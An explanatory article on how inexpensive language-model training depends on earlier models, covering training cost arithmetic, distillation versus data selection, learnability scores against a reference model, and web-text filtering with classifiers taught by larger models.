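# How cheap AI training depends on earlier capable models, and what this means for the spread of capabilities

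## Training costs and the points at which an earlier model enters

A language model is a program that continues text, and training is the process that sets its parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output. The most expensive training runs start from random parameters and take weeks or months on tens of thousands of chips. Many cheaper runs use an existing model, the *predecessor*, to help train a new one, the *successor*. The predecessor may select training data, write some of it, or grade the successor's answers. How much the successor depends on its predecessor matters for estimating the real cost of a cheap run and for understanding capability diffusion, the spread of an ability from the frontier developers, who train the most capable models, to everyone else.

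### What training does and what it costs

Text enters a model as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position the model gives a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the training program compares these probabilities with the token that actually comes next. The *loss* measures the error. It is usually cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct token. A probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69, and a probability of 0.01 gives a loss of 4.6. Training adjusts the parameters in small steps to lower the average loss. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (Hanada, 2026) explains the principle with a coin that lands heads 17 times in 20. A bias of 0.85 makes this outcome most probable, so it is the best guess. In the same way, minimising cross-entropy finds parameters that make the observed text as probable as possible.

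*Pretraining* does this over trillions of tokens of web pages, code and other text, and it takes most of the money. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars. Two shorter stages usually follow. In *supervised fine-tuning*, the developer trains the model to imitate a much smaller set of good examples, using the same kind of loss. In *reinforcement learning*, the model writes its own answers instead of imitating examples, something scores them, and training makes the high-scoring answers more probable. For mathematics, the scorer can be a simple rule that extracts the final number and returns 1 if it matches the known answer and 0 if it doesn't. Researchers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

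Developers count training compute in FLOPs, single arithmetic operations. For a language model the total is roughly

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI training runs, explains the 6 on its methods page, *Estimation*. Passing a token through the model takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. For models that use only some of their parameters for each token, only those active parameters count.

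Suppose a team has eight H100s, a common Nvidia training chip, and wants a good maths model with 7 billion parameters. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes pretraining a general model of that size on 5.9 trillion tokens, which takes about 2.5 × 10²³ FLOPs by the rule above. The training software processed 7,700 tokens per second on each chip, so eight chips would need about three years. At the paper's assumed price of $2 per chip-hour, that would cost about $430,000. The larger *Olmo 3* model, with 32 billion parameters, used a cluster of 1,024 H100s for about 56 days, which comes to $2.75 million at the same price. Pretraining and its follow-up stages took 47 of those days.

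Even the larger run is small by frontier standards. According to Epoch AI, xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025, was the first model with estimated training compute above 10²⁶ FLOPs. The team's eight chips would need more than a thousand years to do that much computation.

So the team will want to use somebody else's model, and what it can do with that model depends on how the developer released it. Anyone can download the parameters of an *open-weight* model, run it on their own chips, see the probability it assigns to any token, and train it further. Other developers keep the parameters private and sell access through an API, an interface that takes a customer's prompt and returns text. The provider sets the price and terms, and can close the customer's account.

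### Where a predecessor can enter

Since three years is too long, the team will almost certainly download an open-weight model and continue training it. The new model then benefits from all the pretraining that produced those parameters, so Epoch AI includes the base model's pretraining when it totals the new model's training compute. An earlier model can also help with the training itself at four points, whether the run starts from downloaded parameters or random ones.

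A predecessor can **select or weight existing data**. The team's chips process about 37 billion tokens in a week, so the choice of tokens matters. The team might collect ten times that amount of mathematical web pages and have a predecessor score each page. Ettinger and colleagues did something similar for part of Olmo 3's pretraining text. They took FineMath, a collection of maths pages from the web, and kept every page that a classifier, a small model that only rates documents, scored at least 3 out of 4. Another method scores each example by its learnability, the gap between the successor's loss on it and the loss of a predecessor, called the *reference model*.

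An earlier model can **write new data**. The team sends a few thousand problems to a stronger model, saves the worked solutions and fine-tunes on them. The fine-tuning takes little chip time. In *PriFT* (2026), a paper on fine-tuning methods, a run on a 7-billion-parameter maths model took about two hours on four H200 chips. The earlier model can also invent the problems. For Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues generated 100 variants of each of 7,500 problems from a standard maths training set, then solutions in Python and discussions of those solutions in conversational English, for a total of 1.14 billion tokens.

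An earlier model can **supply token probabilities to match**. A written solution shows only one token at each position, but the model that wrote it gave a probability to every token in its vocabulary. After "the derivative of x² is", it might put 0.9 on "2", 0.05 on "equal" and the rest elsewhere. The successor, called the *student*, trains to reproduce the probabilities of the earlier model, called the *teacher*. If the teacher gives token v the probability q(v) and the student gives it p(v), the loss at that position is −Σ q(v) log p(v), summed over the vocabulary. The student gets more information from each position this way than it would from a single correct token. The team needs either the teacher's parameters or an API that reports probabilities rather than only text.

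Finally, the predecessor can **grade the successor's answers**. In a reinforcement learning run, the successor attempts each problem several times and the predecessor judges the attempts. A simple rule can check a numerical answer, but a proof is harder to judge because its last line reveals little about whether the steps hold. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a policy paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), similarly notes that verifying 1 + 2 = 3 doesn't require a capable model, while judging whether an entire codebase has been converted correctly into another programming language requires a highly capable one. Short runs of this kind are within the team's means. Those in *PriFT* took about seven hours on four chips, though they stopped at a fixed budget rather than when the models stopped improving. Shin (2025), in *Can A Gamer Train A Mathematical Reasoning Model?*,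 used reinforcement learning to train a maths model of 1.5 billion parameters on a single gaming card.

Real projects mix these. In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) used four models from three companies to make a small maths and science model. They collected 59,029 questions and had Google's Gemini write out reasoning and a solution for each. After some cleaning, two open-weight Qwen models from Alibaba attempted the questions, Anthropic's Claude marked the attempts, and the researchers discarded every question that either Qwen model could already solve. Claude also sorted the questions by subject so that the final 1,000 would be varied. Fine-tuning the larger Qwen model on those 1,000 examples took 26 minutes on 16 H100s. That is about seven chip-hours, or $14 at the Olmo 3 price, excluding the cost of the four earlier models. On the 30 problems of a 2024 American competition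 for strong high-school students, the Qwen model solved 8 before fine-tuning and 15 after, or 17 when the researchers also controlled how long it reasoned before answering.

### Selection and distillation

Gemini's role in s1 was distillation, and the Qwen models' filtering was selection. In *distillation*, the successor trains to predict the predecessor's tokens, using either its written outputs or its probabilities. In *selection*, the successor trains to predict tokens in human data, and the predecessor influences only which data is used.

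In distillation, the student also imitates the teacher's errors. The grader that Muennighoff and colleagues used judged only 53.6% of the solutions in their final 1,000 correct, and they kept the wrong ones on purpose because they cared more about the manner of reasoning than the answers. A model that selects training data poorly instead wastes the training budget on useless pages, but it adds no false statements of its own.

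Distillation and selection also differ in how strong the earlier model has to be. Bengio and colleagues point out that distillation needs an existing teacher, and conclude that it cannot directly push the best models further. Using an earlier model to select or weight training data has no such built-in limit. In *Model Steering*, Wei, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained a model that matches images with captions, using an older OpenAI model as the reference for weighting the data. The run took two days on eight H100s. The new model classified 68.8% of images correctly on ImageNet, a standard test, against 63.3% for its reference. Training on the same data without a reference gave 67.8%, so most of that lead did not come from the reference, but the reference still helped train a model more accurate than itself.

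Some uses of an earlier model are hard to classify. When the earlier model rewrites a human web page, the facts come from a person, but the successor trains to predict the model's sentences, so rewriting counts as distillation. Grading is harder to classify because the successor generates the tokens itself, while the earlier model's grades determine which of them training reinforces. If the grader scores long proofs above correct ones, the successor will learn to write long proofs.

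CNAS uses "distillation" more loosely. Its term "adversarial distillation" means extracting capabilities from American models through unauthorised access on behalf of a foreign adversary, and it includes data cleaning and reward modelling (the grading of answers). This grouping makes sense for a provider monitoring its API, since all these uses draw on the same service. It is less helpful for working out what the later model has learned from the earlier one, because a verdict of "keep" or "discard" on a web page passes on far less than a full solution does.

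The choice of examples can still matter a great deal in a distillation run. When Muennighoff and colleagues picked their 1,000 Gemini solutions at random, or by length or variety alone, the competition score fell by around 30% on average. The test has only 30 problems, so the exact size of the drop is uncertain. Training on the full pool of 59,000 solutions brought no substantial gain over their final selection of 1,000.

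### Three grades of dependence

A training run can use an earlier model without needing it. How much the run depends on that model is determined by the developer's best alternative, meaning the cheapest way to get the same result without it. The earlier model is **necessary** if the developer can't afford any alternative. It **saves resources** if an alternative exists but takes substantially more chips, money or time. It is **replaceable** if something else does the job for about the same price.

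Whether an earlier model is necessary or only saves cost depends on the developer and its goal. The team with eight chips needs a downloaded base model, because pretraining its own would take three years. A laboratory with 1,024 of the same chips could do that pretraining in about nine days, so the download only saves it cost. Using a reference model to select training data also usually only saves cost. Wei and colleagues matched the results of ordinary training with about half the data, and a developer without a reference model could in principle gather more data and train for longer.

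Olmo 3 is a clear case in which one earlier model could be replaced by another. Ettinger and colleagues wanted to use SwallowMath, a set of maths pages rewritten by one of Meta's Llama models, but Llama's licence put restrictions on the text. So they made their own version by giving the same instructions to Qwen3. In short trial runs, the Llama text raised scores by 16.0 points on MATH, a test of competition problems, and by 24.5 on GSM8K, a test of school-level word problems. The Qwen3 text raised them by 18.5 and 27.4. The trials are too rough to rank the two models, but the switch did not lower Olmo 3's quality.

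It matters what replaces a predecessor, though. Ettinger and colleagues replaced one predecessor with another, so they still depended on one. A predecessor that grades numerical answers can instead be replaced by a rule that compares the result with the known answer. Even the known answers are sometimes unnecessary. *CPMobius* (2026), a paper on reinforcement learning without outside training data, describes a method in which the successor answers the same question many times and the most common answer counts as correct. This works only as long as the majority is usually right, because a mistake that most attempts share is also rewarded. The alternative to having a model write the worked solutions is to pay mathematicians, which is feasible for 1,000 problems but not for the billion tokens of practice material in Olmo 3.

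## Selecting and weighting data by comparing losses with a reference model

The best pages for training the eight-chip team's successor model depend on what it has already learned, which changes during training. The learnability score therefore compares the successor's current loss on each page with a fixed reference model's loss on the same page.

### The learnability score

A high loss can mean that the successor has yet to learn something, or that no model could predict the example, as with a mislabeled photograph or a random serial number on a web page. As training proceeds, the loss on learnable examples falls, so the obvious rule of training on the examples with the highest loss increasingly selects noise.

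The opposite rule is to train on text that the reference model predicts well. This removes most of the noise, such as random serial numbers, because the reference can't predict it either. But the reference also has a low loss on stock phrases and cookie notices, so the rule keeps selecting them long after the successor has learned them.

The learnability score combines the two:

learnability = loss of the successor − loss of the reference

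Suppose a batch holds three passages with these losses:

| Passage | Successor's loss | Reference's loss | Learnability | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random serial number (noise) | 5.0 | 4.9 | 0.1 | 0.115 |
| Stock phrase (already learned) | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.115 |
| Step in a proof (learnable) | 3.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 0.770 |

Ranking by the successor's loss would put the serial number first, and ranking by the reference's loss would put the stock phrase first. Ranking by learnability puts the proof step far ahead of both. A method can then train on only the top-scoring passages, or keep them all and weight them. The last column shows exponential weights, calculated by raising e to the power of each score and dividing by the total, so the proof step gets 7.39 / 9.60 = 0.77. The scores can first be divided by a number called the temperature, and a higher temperature makes the weights more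 equal. The table uses a temperature of 1. At 0.5 the proof step would get 96% of the weight, and at 10 it would get 38%.

Mindermann, Brauner and colleagues (2022), in *Prioritized Training on Points that are Learnable*, derived the score from a more basic aim. They wanted to pick the training example that would most reduce the model's loss on a held-out set, meaning data that the model doesn't train on. Testing this directly would require training on every candidate in turn and measuring the result each time. Bayes' rule gives a shortcut. Let D be the data the model has already trained on, H the held-out set, and (x, y) a candidate, such as an image x with its label y. The aim is to maximise the log probability of H after training on the candidate, and this equals

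log p(H | D, (x, y)) = log p(y | x, D, H) + log p(H | D) − log p(y | x, D)

The middle term is the same for every candidate, so it can't affect the choice. A loss is minus a log probability, which leaves

(loss on the candidate after training on D) − (loss on the candidate after training on D and H)

The first term is the successor's current loss on the candidate. The second is the loss of the reference model, which has also been trained on the held-out data. In other words, training on the candidate lowers the model's loss on the held-out set by as much as training on the held-out set lowers its loss on the candidate.

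The exact second term would need a reference that learns alongside the successor. Mindermann and colleagues instead trained a smaller reference once, on the held-out data alone, and stored its loss on every example. These shortcuts change the ranking a good deal. On an easy handwritten-digit task, they compared the practical scores with the closest version of the formula they could compute. The rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orderings, was 0.63 with a frozen reference and 0.51 with a small one. The derivation therefore explains why the score is sensible, but the case for using it has to come from experiments.

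Their largest experiment used Clothing-1M, a set of a million photographs of clothes from the web, many with wrong labels. From each random batch, they trained on the tenth of the images with the highest learnability. Across several network designs, the models matched ordinary training in an average of 18 times fewer steps. One design ended at 72% accuracy, against 70% for ordinary training. Choosing by the successor's loss alone gave 65%, and choosing by the reference's loss alone gave 48%. On another image set, where the researchers had randomised a tenth of the labels, accuracy was 91% when selecting for learnability, 85% when selecting at random and 28% when selecting for high loss.

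The method reduced compute much less than it reduced training steps. Scoring an image takes only a forward pass, which uses about a third of the compute of a training step, but the method scores ten images for every one it trains on. On Clothing-1M, it used 2.7 times fewer FLOPs overall, including those used to train the reference model, which reached only 62% accuracy.

### Scoring single tokens

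A language model has a separate loss at every token, so the score can be calculated for parts of a document. Lin, Gou and colleagues (2024), in *RHO-1*, first checked how much scoring tokens separately might help. They continued training TinyLlama, an open-weight model with 1.1 billion parameters, on 15 billion tokens from mathematical web pages, and tracked its loss on about 320,000 tokens of other text. Loss clearly fell on only 26% of those tokens. It stayed low on 51%, stayed high on 11%, and rose on 12%.

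They then trained a copy of the same base model on 0.5 billion tokens of high-quality maths to serve as the reference. The successor still processes whole pages, so each token has its normal context, but only the 60% of tokens with the highest learnability in each batch count towards the loss. For Mistral, a larger model with 7 billion parameters, they kept 70%.

TinyLlama averaged 38.1% on nine maths tests after this selective training, compared with 21.6% after ordinary training on the same pages. For Mistral the figures were 66.2% and 55.8%. When Lin and colleagues trained TinyLlama on 80 billion tokens of general text, code and maths, selection raised its average score across 15 tests by 6.8 points.

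Two of the paper's comparisons understate the compute behind its results. Lin and colleagues point out that DeepSeekMath, a specialised maths model of the same size as Mistral, needed 500 billion tokens to reach 68.4%. But their own model started from Mistral, which already scored 52.0%, so most of its 66.2% came from Mistral's earlier training. They also count only the selected tokens, 9 billion of 15 billion for TinyLlama. The model still has to process all 15 billion, so the 40% reduction in tokens doesn't cut compute by 40%.

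The benefit depends heavily on what the reference has learned. In another experiment, Lin and colleagues trained the reference on the same web pages as the successor instead of on curated maths. On the six tests that both experiments share, TinyLlama averaged 21.5% with ordinary training, 24.8% in the best run with this reference, and 44.1% with the curated reference. The scoring rule also differed, which may explain some of the 19-point gap between the two references, but a gap that large suggests that most of the benefit came from the curated data. GPT models had written part of that data, so a stronger model's writing helped to determine which tokens counted in the successor's training, even though the successor trained on ordinary web pages.

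The benefit was much smaller in a later fine-tuning test. *Token Utility Is Selection-Conditioned* (2026) compares several ways of choosing tokens when fine-tuning Llama-3.2-3B, a small open-weight model, for maths. The model scored 14.7% on the MATH test with Rho-1's rule, compared with 16.7% when trained on every token. But it lost less of its general ability, averaging 44.9% on four other tests instead of 40.8%. With maths and general ability weighted equally, Rho-1 scored about one point higher than training on every token. Random selection preserved general ability just as well but reached only 11.3% on MATH, so Rho-1's rule did pick useful tokens.

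A training method can also weight tokens instead of keeping or discarding each one. *MuCPT* (2025), a method for adapting a language model to writing about music, divides the loss on each token by an amount that grows with the loss of a reference model trained on good music writing. Tokens with a high reference loss therefore contribute less to training but are not discarded.

### Scoring whole batches

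In *Data curation via joint example selection further accelerates multimodal learning*, Evans, Parthasarathy and colleagues (2024) scored whole batches rather than individual examples. Their method, JEST, trains models that match images with captions. Such a model turns each image and each caption into a list of numbers, and training brings the lists of a matching pair closer together and pushes mismatched ones apart. The loss on a photo of a spaniel therefore depends on the other captions in the batch. If they all describe trucks, the model learns little from telling the right caption from the others. If several describe other breeds of dog, it has to learn what a spaniel looks like. The 30,000 pairs with the best individual scores may therefore not make the best batch.

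JEST builds a batch in these steps:

1. Draw a random "super-batch" of 163,840 image–caption pairs.
2. Compute the successor's numbers for every pair, and load the reference's, which are already on disk.
3. Sample a first chunk of 2,048 pairs, using the exponential weights described above.
4. Score the remaining pairs again, now in combination with the pairs already chosen, and sample another 2,048.
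5. Repeat until 16 chunks make up a batch of 32,768 pairs, a fifth of the super-batch, and train on it.

Sixteen rounds gave batches about as learnable as those from a brute-force search that needed thousands.

Scoring takes a lot of compute. If one forward pass takes F, ordinary training takes 3F per example. JEST runs five forward passes for each pair it keeps. It can reuse one of them for training, which then needs only another 2F, so the total is 7F, or 2.33 times the ordinary amount. Evans and colleagues reduced this with Flexi-JEST, a version that scores images at low resolution. It cuts each image into patches of 32 by 32 pixels instead of 16 by 16, which takes about 72% less compute. The model being trained has to understand coarse images for these scores to be useful, so it also trains on half of each batch at the lower resolution. This reduces the compute for training too, and the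 whole step takes only about 10% more than an ordinary one.

The baseline was SigLIP, a leading image–text model at the time, which had trained on 40 billion examples. JEST matched it with up to 13 times fewer training iterations and about 10 times fewer FLOPs, though these figures come from different versions of JEST. In the main comparison, the full-resolution version trained on 4 billion examples, used 23% of SigLIP's FLOPs and scored 2.8 points higher on average. The low-resolution version used 11% and scored 0.9 points higher. Part of its reduction in compute comes from training on coarse images, which would reduce the compute needed for any run. The FLOP counts also exclude training the reference model.

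Evans and colleagues call the reference's contribution "data quality bootstrapping". They trained the reference on a small set of pairs that had passed strict filters for image quality, text quality and how well the two matched. It therefore has a low loss on pairs that resemble its training data, so the score favours similar pairs in a much larger, messier collection. The successor then gets much of the quality of the small set and the variety of the large one. Their best reference averaged 70.2% on eight tests, against 76.4% for SigLIP, and beat SigLIP on two of them. The successor trained with it averaged 78.2% and beat SigLIP on six. The reference scored 64.1% on recognising car models, and the successor scored 89.5%.

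This also made it unnecessary to filter the large collection beforehand. Without that filtering, ImageNet accuracy with ordinary training fell from 73.6% to 69.4%, while accuracy with JEST's best version fell only from 76.9% to 76.7%. The strict selection was instead applied to the reference model's own training data, and producing that data required another earlier model. When Evans and colleagues enlarged the curated set to about 600 million pairs, many captions didn't fit their images well enough, so they replaced those with captions from PaLI, a Google model that describes pictures.

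Wei and colleagues couldn't reproduce the gains on a smaller scale. They used the JEST code with only minor changes, on 192 million pairs in batches of 5,120, and tried three reference models. The resulting models scored between 56.0% and 56.6% on ImageNet, while a model trained without a reference scored 67.4%. This doesn't refute the original result, which came from much larger-scale training, with 256 of Google's chips and a collection of about a billion pairs. But it suggests that a team with eight chips shouldn't count on a tenfold saving.

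### A theory of training against a reference

Mindermann and colleagues' derivation concerns a single choice at a single moment. It gives no guarantee about the finished model. In *Model Steering*, Wei and colleagues put the score inside an overall training objective and proved a bound on the result. They call the method DRRho, from "distributionally robust optimisation" and RHO loss. Writing θ for the successor's parameters and z₁ to zₙ for the training examples, the objective is

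F(θ) = max over p of Σ pᵢ [loss(θ, zᵢ) − loss(reference, zᵢ)]

The weights pᵢ add up to 1 and are chosen to make the successor look as bad as possible compared with the reference. The limit ρ/n controls how far they can move from equal weights. The successor is trained to make F small, so it has to do well even under the least favourable weighting this limit allows.

The selection method depends on how the limit measures distance from equal weights. If the limit only forbids weights above 1/k, the opponent does best by putting 1/k on each of the k examples with the highest learnability and nothing on the rest. F is then the average score of those k examples, and minimising it amounts to top-k selection. Mindermann and colleagues also use top-k selection, as does Rho-1, but both apply it within each batch, while the objective ranks the whole training set.

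A smoother way to measure the distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ pᵢ log(n pᵢ), which is zero for equal weights and grows as they become uneven. Suppose the opponent pays a price τ for each unit of it. Writing sᵢ for the learnability of example i, the opponent maximises

Σ pᵢ sᵢ − τ Σ pᵢ log(n pᵢ)

At the maximum, shifting a little weight from one example to another gains nothing, so sᵢ − τ log(n pᵢ) must be the same for every example. Solving for the weights gives

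pᵢ = exp(sᵢ/τ) / Σ exp(sⱼ/τ)

These are the exponential weights from the three-passage example, with τ as the temperature. Once the weights are fixed, the reference's loss is a constant and drops out of the update to θ. Each example moves the successor in the same direction as in ordinary training, and the reference only affects how far.

The bound concerns R, a model's expected loss on new data. With high probability,

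R(successor) ≤ R(best) + √(2ρ · Var / n) + C₂/n

where "best" is the best model that the successor's architecture allows, and Var is the variance, across examples, of the best model's loss minus the reference's. In the corresponding bound without a reference, Var is the variance of the best model's loss on its own. That tends to be large, because some examples are hard for every model. A well-trained reference finds mostly the same examples hard, so subtracting its loss removes much of the variation.

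Wei and colleagues tested this on 200,000 training pairs, using trained models in place of the unknown best model. With a reference, the variance was 38% lower for images and 42% lower for captions. The bound contains the square root of the variance, so this term shrinks modestly, by less than a quarter.

In the experiments, the exponential weights apply to the wrong captions for each image and the wrong images for each caption, so the successor concentrates on the mismatches that the reference can already recognize but the successor can't. The main run scored 68.84% on ImageNet, compared with 63.32% for its OpenAI reference. It also beat the closest baseline, which was built on the same code but had no reference, by 1.5 points. On a broader set of 38 tests, it beat that baseline by only half a point. The reference helped much more when data was scarce. With 12 million pairs instead of 192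 million, it raised the ImageNet score from 43.5% to almost 50%.

### How much data the reference saves

Wei and colleagues draw a much bolder conclusion from the same theory. The bound holds for comparison with any model in the successor's family, so they compare the successor with the reference itself. The difference between the reference's loss and itself is zero on every example, so the variance term disappears:

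R(successor) ≤ R(reference) + C₂/n

In standard theory, a reference trained in the ordinary way on m examples performs within roughly 1/√m of the best model. The successor does about as well once C₂/n is no larger than 1/√m, so n only has to grow in proportion to √m. OpenAI's reference learned from 400 million pairs, so √m is 20,000.

This doesn't mean 20,000 pairs would be enough. The proof assumes that the reference and the successor belong to the same family of models, which in practice means they have the same architecture. In the main run their architectures differed, because the reference divided images into larger patches than the successor did. The comparison also treats both training sets as samples of the same kind of data, but OpenAI's set was private and collected separately.

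A bigger problem is C₂, which the square-root claim leaves out as a constant. By the paper's own definitions, C₂ is at least

150 × M × d × (3.8 + 2 log n)

where M is the range of possible losses and d is the VC dimension, a measure of how many different patterns a family of models can fit. For neural networks, d generally grows with the number of parameters, and these models have more than a hundred million. Even if d were only one million, C₂/n for 192 million pairs would be about 33 times M. The bound would then allow the successor to be worse than the reference by 33 times the largest possible difference, which is no guarantee at all.

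The experiments support this. With 12 million pairs, 600 times √m, the successor was still more than 13 points behind its reference on ImageNet. By 192 million pairs, it had overtaken the reference. Wei and colleagues tested data efficiency against a less demanding standard, which was whether a successor trained with a reference on part of a data set could match ordinary training on all of it. With OpenAI's model as the reference, half the pairs were enough, both on a set of 9 million and on one of 12 million. With a weaker reference that they had trained themselves, three quarters of the pairs gave better results than ordinary training on all of them. Halving the data a team has to collect is useful, but it is a much smaller saving than reducing the amount to its square root.

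### Recent uses in language models

Researchers still use the score for language models, including in continued pretraining, where a developer trains an existing model further on text from a new field. This usually makes the model worse at other things, so developers mix in some of its original training text, which is called replay. With too little replay the model still loses earlier abilities, but too much slows its learning of the new field.

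*Replay on Demand* (Thede, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses learnability to set the balance between new and replay text automatically, with a different reference model for each. For text from the new field, the reference is a copy of the model that has already trained on that field until it stopped improving. For replay text, it is the original model, so the score shows how much the successor has forgotten, measured by the rise in its loss since the start. Both scores are in the same units, so the method ranks old and new passages together and puts the top half in the batch. Every replay passage begins with a score of zero, so the model first trains on the new field. As it starts to forget a subject, passages on that subject rise in the ranking.

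The tests used legal and German text and models of 4 to 35 billion parameters. When Nvidia's 12-billion-parameter Nemotron learned legal text, the method reduced forgetting by 43% compared with a fixed 10% share of replay, while the model learned the new material equally well. The original training text for Alibaba's Qwen models isn't public, so their replay text had to come from Nemotron's. The method still reduced the rise in loss, but its advantage on test questions was smaller.

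The original model needs no extra training to serve as a reference, but the specialist copy needs a full training run on the new field before the main run can begin. Scoring twice as many passages as the model trains on also adds about two thirds to the compute of each step. Thede and colleagues gave the competing methods the same number of training tokens, so their comparison doesn't count this extra work. However, a developer using fixed shares may need several runs to find good shares, while Thede and colleagues' method needs only one run.

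Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Target Select for Itself*, show how easily the choice of reference can make a selection method go wrong. They studied LESS, a method for choosing fine-tuning examples that first trains a copy of the model briefly and then judges the candidates at several points along that training. They made six versions that differed only in the data for the brief training. The top 500 examples of any two versions overlapped by between 7% and 67%. After fine-tuning on the different selections, models scored between 57.4 and 62.6 on a multilingual question-answering test. Training on every candidate gave 62.3, so selection raised the score by at most 0.3 points and lowered it by as much as 4.9.

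Their remedy is to train the copy on a few examples of the target task, then favor the candidates whose loss falls by the largest proportion between an early and a late point in that training. This measure is close to learnability, with the early copy in place of the successor and the late copy as the reference. Selection took 69% less chip time than with LESS.

Other methods use no reference model. *The Best Instruction-Tuning Data are Those That Fit* (Zhang, Dai and Peng, 2025) collects answers to each question from several models and fine-tunes the successor on the one to which it already assigns the highest probability. This is the answer with the lowest loss, so the rule is the reverse of the one that favours hard examples. It works because a separate check has already removed the wrong answers, which a reference model would otherwise have to detect. Fine-tuned this way, Mistral averaged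 36.3% on coding and maths tests, compared with 32.7% when all the answers came from the strongest model in the group. Predecessors still wrote many of the answers from which the method selects.

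## Filtering web text with classifiers taught by a larger model

A reference model has to compute a loss on every candidate, which takes a lot of compute for a whole web crawl, and learnability scores go out of date as the successor trains. Developers who build pretraining corpora usually have a large model rate a small sample of pages once, train a much smaller model to predict those ratings, and use the small model to score the remaining pages. This takes less compute, and the scores don't depend on any particular successor, so one team can do the work and publish the result for others.

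### The FineWeb-Edu pipeline

Much current practice follows a corpus from Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models and data sets. Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024), in *The FineWeb Datasets*, started from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that goes back to 2007. They used simple rules to discard pages that weren't in English or repeated themselves, removed near-duplicates, and then applied more rules, one of which discarded pages where few lines ended in punctuation. This left FineWeb, a corpus of 15 trillion tokens. They extracted its educational part, FineWeb-Edu, in four steps:

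1. Llama-3-70B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Meta with 70 billion parameters, scored 460,000 random pages from 0 to 5 for educational value. The instructions told it to add up points criterion by criterion. They also told it to focus on grade-school and middle-school knowledge, so that it wouldn't favour highly technical pages such as research abstracts.
2. An existing embedding model, which turns a text into a list of numbers that summarises its content, processed each page. The researchers left that model unchanged and trained only a linear regression on top of it, with one weight for each number, to predict Llama's score. They used 410,000 pages for training and kept 50,000 for checking.
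3. This small classifier scored all of FineWeb, which took 6,000 H100-hours, or $12,000 at the Olmo 3 price.
4. The researchers kept every page with a rounded score of at least 3. About 9% of the text remained, 1.3 trillion tokens.

On the 50,000 held-out pages, the classifier's decisions matched Llama's with an F1 score of 82%. F1 combines the share of pages the classifier kept that Llama would also have kept with the share of Llama's choices that the classifier found.

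Having Llama process all of FineWeb would have cost far more than having it label only the sample. At two operations per parameter for each token, the full dataset would require about 2.1 × 10²⁴ FLOPs, more than eight times the compute used to pretrain the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3. At the speed of that training run, this would take 1.8 million chip-hours and cost $3.6 million, more than the larger Olmo 3 model cost to develop. Llama could process all 460,000 pages in the sample in about 55 chip-hours, assuming a thousand tokens per page.

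Using an API can be even more expensive. In *LittleLearner*, Li, Zeller and colleagues (2026) wanted a corpus of only elementary-school material. They estimated that labeling every page of FineWeb-Edu by school grade with Google's Gemini Flash would cost about $46 million, even though FineWeb-Edu is less than a tenth the size of FineWeb. So they added more filtering stages. A rule based on the age at which children learn each word removed the hardest pages, and a very cheap classifier went over the rest. A classifier 50 times as expensive then checked only the 266 million pages on which the first two stages agreed.

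To measure the filter's effect, Penedo and colleagues trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on 350 billion tokens from each corpus. Filtering raised the score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of academic subjects, from 33% to 37%, and on ARC, a set of school science questions, from 46% to 57%. The model trained on FineWeb-Edu reached 33.6% on MMLU after 38 billion tokens. A model trained on Matrix, the next-best open corpus on that test, needed 300 billion tokens to reach the same score. Penedo and colleagues call this almost ten times fewer tokens, though the ratio is about eight.

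Guessing gives 25% on MMLU, so all these models were still weak. The gains were largest on tests that resemble school exams, and filtering added only about two points averaged over all eight tests. A stricter threshold than 3 would have raised scores on the knowledge tests but lowered them on others, such as HellaSwag, which tests whether a model can pick the most plausible continuation of an everyday scene. The model trained on FineWeb-Edu was better at predicting Wikipedia, academic papers and code, and worse at predicting Reddit and ordinary web pages.

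### Other ways to teach the classifier

An earlier model can also shape a filter without judging any pages itself. *DataComp-LM* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2024) set up a competition, DCLM, in which participants filter the same pool of web text and train the same model on what they keep. The organisers' own entry, DCLM-Baseline, filters with fastText, a classifier that uses only the words and pairs of neighbouring words on a page. They trained it on 200,000 examples of good text and 200,000 random web pages. The classifier then estimated the probability that each new page belonged with the good examples, and the organisers kept the top 10%.

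The good examples came from two sources. One was a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations, with each question paired with its most popular answer. The other was a set of 100,000 entries from OpenHermes 2.5, a collection of instructions and responses. OpenHermes consists of "primarily GPT-4 generated data", according to a model card republished by FriendliAI, a company that runs open models for customers. So GPT-4, a closed model, wrote much of the text that the filter learned from as examples of good writing, although its answers never entered the corpus.

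The choice of examples made a large difference. Li and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter models on text selected by several versions of the filter and averaged their scores on 22 tests, rescaled so that guessing scores 0 and a perfect result scores 100. The average was 41.0 when the good examples came from OpenHermes and Reddit, 37.5 when they came from a mixture like the one OpenAI used for GPT-3, and 35.7 when they were Wikipedia pages. In smaller trials, they also used a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to classify each page as suitable or unsuitable for training. That gave 28.6, compared with 27.5 for no quality filter and 30.2 for fastText, a word-counting program trained on good examples.

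The final DCLM model had 7 billion parameters and was trained on 2.6 trillion tokens, mostly from DCLM-Baseline. It scored 64% on MMLU. Meta's Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters scored 66% but took 6.6 times as much compute to train.

Whether DCLM-Baseline or FineWeb-Edu is better depends on the test. When Li and colleagues trained on 280 billion tokens of each, DCLM-Baseline scored 50.8% on MMLU and FineWeb-Edu 37.3%. They also found that the two scored about the same on MMLU with different testing software. In *SmolLM2* (2025), a report on training a small model, FineWeb-Edu did better on MMLU and the science tests, and DCLM-Baseline did better on HellaSwag and everyday reasoning. A 60/40 mixture kept most of both advantages. The filters choose rather different parts of the web. *Nemotron-CC* (2024), which describes an Nvidia corpus, compared the 1,000 websites that each classifier favoured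 most in one crawl, and only 368 were on both lists. Nvidia therefore combined several classifiers.

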